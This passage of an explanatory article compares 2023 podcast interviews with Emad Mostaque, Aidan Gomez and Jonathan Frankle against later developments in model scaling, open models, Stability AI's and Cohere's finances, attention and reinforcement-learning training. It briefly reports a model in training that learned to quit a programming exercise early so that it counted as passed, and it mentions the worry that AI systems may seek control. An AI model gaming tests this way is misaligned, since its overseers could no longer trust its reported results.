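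Biewald was right that the largest models would keep growing. Kimi K3 is far larger than GPT-3, but its design, called a mixture of experts, lets it leave most of its parameters idle at any moment. Mostaque had mentioned this design as the way forward. The experts are parts of one model that learn together, and a small component chooses which of them to use for each fragment of text, though Mostaque described them as several models that are good at different things.

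Mostaque was more accurate about small models. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, over ninety times as many per parameter as DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Training a small model for this long does not produce the best model for a given training budget, but it can be worth the money because a company pays for training once and for running the model every time someone uses it. On 3 November 2026 Willison published a post about running Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop.

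Many good small models depend on large ones, however. In 2025 DeepSeek tried two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model to reason. With reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 47 per cent on a mathematics competition. When fine-tuned instead on answers generated by the much larger R1, it scored 73 per cent. If large models had disappeared, as Mostaque expected, developers would have lost their best source of training data for small ones.

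Mostaque called data the most underrated topic in machine learning and thought that models could get better results with 10 to 100 times less of it. Biewald agreed that quality mattered, saying that at his previous company, cleaning the data had always improved a model the most, but he could never persuade customers to do enough of it. The industry has since spent heavily on better data, but it has also used more. Llama 3 was trained on fifty times as much text as GPT-3.

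### GPT-3 in six hours

Mostaque argued that compute was ceasing to be a bottleneck. He said he knew of three new clusters of 20,000 H100s, the successor to the A100, and that one cluster could probably train GPT-3 in six hours.

Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but chips are sometimes idle, so 40 per cent of that is a reasonable average for a large training run. At that rate, 20,000 H100s do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would train GPT-3 in about 11 hours. To finish in Mostaque's six hours, they would have to average 73 per cent of their peak. He was too optimistic by a factor of about two, which is close for a remark in conversation. By the same method, Stability's own 4,000 A100s would have needed about a week.

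But the conclusion he drew from this was wrong, because companies did not keep training models the size of GPT-3. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would keep the same 20,000 H100s busy for a month. Biewald noticed at the time that Mostaque had built his company on the insight that researchers lacked compute, but was now predicting they would need less of it. He asked whether Mostaque would spend his money differently. Mostaque said he no longer needed to expand compute without limit and was hiring a data team of a couple of dozen people.

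### Profit and control

Mostaque expected models from different makers to converge in quality, with an open version always available. "The value can't be in models if they can do anything, right?" he said. Biewald asked how a company devoted to opening up models could then make money.

Stability planned to sell services, building private models from large customers' archives, such as Hello Kitty's pictures or Bollywood's music. Mostaque compared this to companies that sell support for free database software. Joe Spisak, a product director at Meta, later made a similar point in Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*. He advised founders to use open models and to treat their data and their contact with users as the advantage that competitors cannot copy.

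Mostaque himself described a difference that weakens the comparison with databases. Hundreds or thousands of people contribute to a large open-source program, he said, but a team of two to ten can make a model. Model developers cannot spread the work over many volunteers in the same way, and somebody has to pay for the chips. Once Stability had paid, any rival could offer the same services with the same model. When Biewald raised this, Mostaque said he hoped others would release more open models, because then he would not have to.

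Biewald also asked what happened when a community disagreed about morals. Stability's staff had already split over sexual images, and the company had decided to stop releasing models that could make them. Mostaque said people who disagreed in a wider community could fork the model, taking a copy and developing it their own way. Biewald replied that a meaningful fork would need compute, so the dissenters would have to ask Stability for it. Mostaque agreed "100%" that his company had a lot of control. He planned to make the communities independent and to press governments to let these communities use their supercomputers.

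Mostaque's answer works for fine-tuning, which a dissenter can do at home, but not for pre-training a new model. A vote among developers doesn't change that while one company pays for the chips. EleutherAI did become an independent non-profit in 2023, with other donors besides Stability. Rombach left Stability in 2024 and founded Black Forest Labs, a fork of sorts funded by venture capital, which made Flux.

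By then Stability was in serious trouble. It rented its chips, and Forbes reported in 2024 that it had been on course to spend $99 million on compute from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave in 2023, against $11 million in sales. Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024, saying he wanted to work on decentralised AI. That June a group of investors including Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, rescued the company, and Prem Akkaraju, who had run a visual effects studio, took over as chief executive.

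Stability's business since then has looked much like the one Mostaque described to Biewald, but without the free compute. In 2025 it took an investment from the advertising group WPP and agreed to develop tools with Universal Music, Warner Music and the games company Electronic Arts. That November it won most of a copyright case that the picture agency Getty Images had brought in London. Mostaque's guess about where the money would be was reasonable, but he could not pay for training open models until it arrived.

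### Meta, EleutherAI and open models in 2026

Biewald also asked two other guests why they released models. In Weights & Biases' *Bridging AI & Science*, from December 2023, Spisak said that Meta used the technology behind its Llama models in its own products and learned quickly from what outsiders did with them, especially about safety. Biewald asked whether it was dangerous that a company could never take an open model back. Spisak said that was the nature of open source and that the good should outweigh the harm. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, appeared in May 2023, and the notes to *How EleutherAI Trains and Releases LLMs* (Biewald, 2023) list how models memorise text and why researchers need access to models. Biderman told the podcast Changelog Interviews that the group trained models mostly to study them, and EleutherAI says it wants more than a handful of companies to be able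 to do so. The two motives lead to different releases. Researchers need the training text to find out what a model has memorised, and EleutherAI publishes its text. Spisak said Meta kept Llama 2's training text secret, partly for competitive reasons.

Meta's motive was also easier to reverse. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release. That August OpenAI, by contrast, released its first open language models since GPT-2. As of late 2026, the best open models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. American companies also build on Chinese models. According to the Weights & Biases episode list, Biewald's April 2025 interview with a founder of Cursor covered why the coding tool had chosen DeepSeek's models early.

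Mostaque told Biewald that open models would always lag behind closed ones, because anyone can take an open model, improve it and keep the result private. A lag of months gives defenders a little time to prepare for what closed models can already do. In August 2026 Biderman doubted that wide access to AI would favour attackers over defenders in computer security in the long run. But she also said that if safety were the only goal, nobody should be developing the most advanced models.

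## Cohere: Aidan Gomez on the limits of scaling and selling to businesses

Aidan Gomez also wanted many more people to use language models, but he meant to charge for them. He is chief executive of Cohere, which he and two partners founded in Toronto in 2019. In 2017, as a student intern at Google, he co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* with seven others. The paper introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and almost every large language model since. Biewald released their 51-minute conversation on 20 April 2023 as *Scaling LLMs and Accelerating Adoption with Aidan Gomez at Cohere*.

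### Would the transformer appear again?

Biewald asked Gomez how often the transformer would turn up if history were run 1,000 times. Gomez said he does not think the transformer is that fundamental, and that it is "really unlikely that the transformer is optimal".

Most earlier language models were recurrent networks. They read a text one word at a time and carried a fixed-size summary forward, so they tended to lose early details, and a chip had to finish each word before starting the next. In a transformer, each word can draw directly on all the earlier ones through an operation called attention.

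Gomez described attention as a "soft lookup". An ordinary lookup finds one entry in a table, while a soft one reads many entries and blends them, giving some more weight than others. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It scores each earlier token by multiplying that token's key with the current token's query, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and blends the values in those proportions:

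output = Σ *wᵢvᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*) / Σ exp(*q*·*kⱼ*/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists. In "The cup fell off the shelf, and it broke", a model processing "it" might give "cup" a weight of 0.7, "shelf" 0.2 and the other words a total of 0.1. Training sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody writes rules for assigning these weights.

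Biewald wondered whether people would find the idea of attention so profound if it had a duller name. Gomez agreed that the name had helped, because people can picture attention more easily than something from database software.

Gomez cared more that a design should "saturate compute", or keep the chips busy. GPUs run fastest when they multiply large tables of numbers. They slow down when there are many small steps between the multiplications, or when chips have to wait for each other's results. Biewald objected that the plainest neural network, little more than a stack of big multiplications, should then be the best. Gomez said the transformer was very close to that. But a plain network that handles each word separately cannot learn how words relate, so a design also needs some way to connect them. He thought a huge range of designs would meet both conditions and perform equally well.

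The industry stays with the transformer partly because engineers have tuned their software, and even the chips' built-in routines, to run it fast. Gomez guessed that a new design would start out about 20 per cent slower, which might add a million dollars to the cost of a big model. A rival design therefore has to be much better before anyone has reason to switch.

He thought long texts might provide that reason. Attention compares every token with every other, so going from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 raises the number of comparisons sixteenfold, from 64 million to 1,024 million. This hardly matters with short texts, because the rest of the network needs far more computation. In a model with GPT-3's dimensions, the comparisons for the last of 8,000 tokens would add about 11 per cent to the rest of the computation. At 32,000 tokens they would add 43 per cent, and at a million they would take almost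 fourteen times as much computation as everything else.

Gomez's candidate to replace the transformer was the state-space model. Like a recurrent network, it carries a memory forward, but many chips can train it in parallel. Some companies have since combined the two designs, as AI21 did in its Jamba model in 2024. Cohere kept attention but limited its range in most layers. In its Command A model, from March 2025, three of every four layers cover only the previous 4,096 tokens, and the fourth covers the whole text.

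Biewald had put the same question to Jonathan Frankle, chief scientist of MosaicML, a company that trained models for other businesses, in an interview recorded in December 2022 and released the following April. In the Gradient Dissent episode *Jonathan Frankle*, he says there is something fundamental about attention, though he cannot say what, and that researchers would have found it eventually. He had bet a colleague that transformers would remain the standard for language for about another five years. So far his prediction looks more accurate than Gomez's, though the sunk investment Gomez described may be the reason.

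### Running out of teachers

Biewald asked whether data would be the next limit on large models, and Gomez said it already was. He described a language model as a stack of layers, each added by training on new data with hardly any change in design. The base model, at the bottom, is trained on perhaps a trillion tokens of web text. It has broad knowledge but is erratic, and changing one word of a request can determine whether it responds as intended. Next, people write instructions with good responses, and fine-tuning on these produces a model that does what users ask. Fine-tuning on human conversations then produces one that can hold a dialogue.

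The upper layers need far less data, but it has to be much cleaner. Cohere could use almost anything from the web in pre-training, but one or two wrong examples at the later stages could send a model in a bad direction. Gomez said this had shocked him. Good examples are also expensive. He mentioned lawyers at $1,000 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 half-hour answers would cost $5 million.

Gomez therefore predicted that once a model did a task as well as the average person, average people would have nothing more to teach it, so its makers would turn to experts. Once it matched the best expert, no human could teach it, and it would have to improve by working with itself and testing itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this in chess and Go by playing against copies of itself. Its opponent improved at the same rate as it did, and the rules of the game determined who had won. Gomez said it was much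 harder to see how a language model could do the same.

In this argument, teaching means showing someone how to do a task. But people can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so they can keep teaching a model for a while after it becomes better at the task than they are. OpenAI's training on human feedback relied on this ability.

Biewald suggested that programming might be easier than other fields because answers are easy to check. Gomez agreed that code had this advantage but warned that tests can miss subtle bugs with catastrophic consequences. He also said that transforming productivity would mean automating a lot of work that has nothing to do with code.

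Biewald had identified the area where the method would succeed. In January 2025 DeepSeek explained how it had trained R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a batch of answers to each problem, and a program marks them right or wrong by comparing the final result with a known one or by running the code on tests. Training then makes the better answers more likely. Suppose 4 answers out of 16 are right, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The problems therefore have to get harder as the model improves. This happened automatically for AlphaZero because it played against itself, so its opponent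 improved as it did.

People still supply many of the problems and tests. In Biewald's September 2025 interview with Edwin Chen of Surge AI, the two discussed the practice environments Chen's company builds for models, according to the Weights & Biases episode list. They also discussed why agreement between data labellers is a poor measure of quality for difficult work such as poetry and mathematics. So Gomez was right about the move to experts, but many of them now design exercises as well as write example answers.

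Both of his caveats have held up too. In 2025 OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to quit a programming exercise early in a way that made it count as passed. Proof-checking software is harder to fool because it verifies every step of an argument as well as the result. No equivalent exists for legal opinions or sales plans, though Carina Hong, whose company Axiom builds AI for this kind of checking, told Biewald in February 2026 how it might extend from mathematics to software and hardware.

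### Selling models, and copying them

Cohere aimed to sell to businesses, and Gomez blamed their slow adoption of language models on mundane obstacles such as data privacy. Biewald asked whether a customer could use Cohere's models without its data leaving its own systems. Gomez said yes, because Cohere could install a model in the customer's virtual private cloud (a walled-off part of a cloud provider's data centre) and would see none of the data.

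Gomez said he loved open source and was glad that groups such as EleutherAI existed. But he said giving away your intellectual property "tends to be a bad business model", and he wanted to do this work for the rest of his life.

In March 2024 Cohere compromised by publishing the parameters of its Command R model for non-commercial use, so researchers could study the model but businesses still had to pay. In July 2026 it signed a letter by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in support of open models. Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, names Anthropic as the one big AI company that did not sign. Nvidia has invested in Cohere and sells chips to people who run open models.

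Keeping a model closed protects a business only if others cannot copy it through the API. Biewald raised Alpaca, a small Stanford model released a month earlier, which seemed to show that they could. The Stanford team gave an OpenAI model 175 human-written instructions and answers as examples, and it generated 52,000 more for less than $500. The team then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the results in three hours on eight A100s, for less than $100. In a blind comparison by its student developers, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89.

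Gomez thought people had exaggerated or misunderstood this. He said a small model can match a large one on 15 or 30 chosen tasks, but it loses the large model's generality. Alpaca's price also excludes Meta's pre-training of LLaMA, which took about 82,000 chip-hours, while Alpaca needed only 24 more. The following month, a Berkeley group led by Arnav Gudibande found that human raters liked such imitations, but mostly because the models had picked up the original's style and not because they had gained much factual knowledge.

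Gomez was therefore right about Alpaca, but his answer should not have reassured him much about Cohere. A bank that wants to sort complaints and summarise contracts may need only a few of those 15 or 30 tasks. He said that a customer who knows its task can switch to a much smaller, cheaper model, and a company other than Cohere could supply it.

Gomez and Frankle disagreed about how much customers would train for themselves. Gomez thought most should start by writing better prompts and giving the model relevant documents, and fine-tune only when nothing else would improve the results. He did not yet see much demand for fine-tuning. Frankle expected hundreds of companies, possibly thousands, to train large models from scratch. He compared MosaicML to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. He told Biewald that "your data is your identity" and that companies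 had more data than they realised. One customer had been using a model trained on a standard academic image dataset, even though it had nine petabytes of its own images.

Frankle's forecast suited his company and Biewald's, which were partners. It also depended on price, since a customer who would never pay $10 million for a model might consider paying $100,000. Prices fell, but that also made models built by others cheaper. Databricks, a data software company, bought MosaicML for $1.3 billion in the summer of 2023. Biewald's 2025 guests were divided. DeepL's chief executive explained why his company does not fine-tune a model for each customer, while Arvind Jain of Glean, which makes search software for companies, discussed the value of small models trained for one purpose.

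### Is $10 billion necessary?

Biewald pointed out that Cohere had raised much less than OpenAI or Anthropic. He thought his own market was probably winner-take-all, or winner-take-most, and asked why foundation models would be different. Gomez answered that a monopoly would be bad for customers, though that is no reason to expect competition. He also said the leading companies were all within a few months of each other. This was better evidence, though it showed only that nobody had pulled ahead yet.

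Gomez called Cohere proof that a company can build a "very smart model" without $10 billion, roughly what Microsoft was reportedly putting into OpenAI. He did not want to hand half the company to a technology giant and make it a subsidiary. Cohere would instead raise money in stages as it proved its worth to investors.

By the autumn of 2025 Cohere had raised about $1.6 billion, and investors valued it at $7 billion. Its revenue that year was $240 million, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). In October 2026 it announced a funding round of up to C$7 billion, about $5 billion. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) cites a valuation of $20.5 billion before the new money, which is 85 times Cohere's 2025 revenue. Cohere says its recurring revenue grew by more than 165 per cent in a year and its customer count grew twentyfold to 300. That would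 mean it had only about 15 customers a year earlier, so the count probably leaves out small accounts.

If the round fills, Cohere will have raised more than $6 billion in all, still less than $10 billion. The money has been enough to build a substantial business, but it has not put Cohere level with the leaders. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) says the company will "now be able to develop far more advanced models", which suggests that a lack of money had been holding it back. Several companies are still competing to build the best models, so Biewald's single winner has not appeared. Cohere has done well less by having the best models than by giving customers control over where a model runs and who sees the data, much as Gomez described in 2023.

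Cohere's independence is harder to judge. No technology giant owns half of it. Schwarz Group, a German retailer, is leading the new funding round, and Canada will invest up to C$1.6 billion, which would buy about 4.5 per cent at the announced valuation. In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and spend C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure in the country by 2030. The government will pay in stages and check progress, so it will have more influence than its share alone would give it. Cohere has also agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German company that Schwarz backs. Regulators still have to approve the merger, which Cohere says will give it more than 1,000 employees and a second headquarters in Berlin.

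Biewald returned to small companies on 1 December 2025, in a 15-minute interview with Cristóbal Valenzuela of Runway, the video company that had helped make Stable Diffusion. According to the notes to *The Engineering Behind the World's Most Advanced Video AI* (Biewald, 2025), a focused research team outpaced Google and Meta. Runway's new model, Gen-4.5, had just taken first place in an Artificial Analysis ranking, in which people choose between two videos without knowing who made them. Valenzuela told CNBC that Runway had beaten trillion-dollar companies "with a team of 100 people" (eWeek, *Runway Launches Gen-4.5 AI Video Model*).

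The team was small, but Runway had raised more than $500 million, according to Fortune (2025). Gen-4.5 also led only among models that produce no sound, according to ETCentric's *Runway Gen-4.5 Video Debuts at No. 1 on Video Arena Chart* (2025). Google's and OpenAI's best video models could also generate sound. First place in such a ranking can also rest on a slight preference, since a 20-point lead under its scoring system means that viewers choose the leader's video about 53 per cent of the time.

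### AGI and synthetic text

Gomez had told Biewald that the first generative models led him to expect interesting AI decades sooner. Biewald said the same had happened to him, and that AGI now seemed possible within their lifetimes. He asked whether Gomez thought about AGI at work.

Gomez said he spent his time on making models more useful, which he thought was on the way to AGI anyway. He was glad that some people studied AGI, but said it had taken over the public conversation about AI and that many of the dangers people feared were overstated. He was more worried about machine-written text in political debate, and wanted social networks to verify which accounts belonged to people. Biewald was surprised that there wasn't more of this text already, since it was cheap and good. Gomez replied that there might be, and that readers wouldn't notice.

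An experiment revealed in 2025 later supported him on that point. Researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debate forum, and they said no user had voiced suspicion. Verification would have helped only partly, because a verified person can paste in a model's text.

Gomez's account of training gives reason for more concern about AGI than he showed. If a model becomes so good at a task that the best experts cannot teach it anything, they will also find it hard to tell whether its work is sound. They will have to rely on tests, and he had just told Biewald that tests can miss catastrophic errors. He had also once misjudged the pace of AI by decades. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and an early investor in Cohere, left Google less than two weeks after the episode came out so he could speak freely about the risks.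 He argued that copies of a digital model can share what each one learns, which people cannot do, and that a system with almost any goal has reason to seek more control. In Gomez's favour, no model of 2023 was close to being dangerous in this way, and social networks could have acted on bots at once.

Frankle was more dismissive of AGI. He told Biewald that many people used the term cynically to raise money, and that networks like the one behind ChatGPT would never reach general intelligence. Biewald called this a very strong claim for someone so committed to evidence, and asked more than once what such a network could never do. Frankle would not name a test, but pointed out that ChatGPT lost track of long conversations. Command A can take in 256,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels, so that example is now dated. Frankle also worried that models sound equally confident when they are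 wrong, as when one named a falcon as the fastest marine mammal. This worry was closer to Gomez's.

Gomez has not changed his mind much. *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reported that he "challenged doomsday predictions" at a Canadian AI conference in September 2026. That same week, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported his view that a small group of Silicon Valley companies should not be left in charge of making AI safe. Many people who fear AGI far more than he does would agree. The position is also convenient for Cohere, which sells governments an alternative to those companies.
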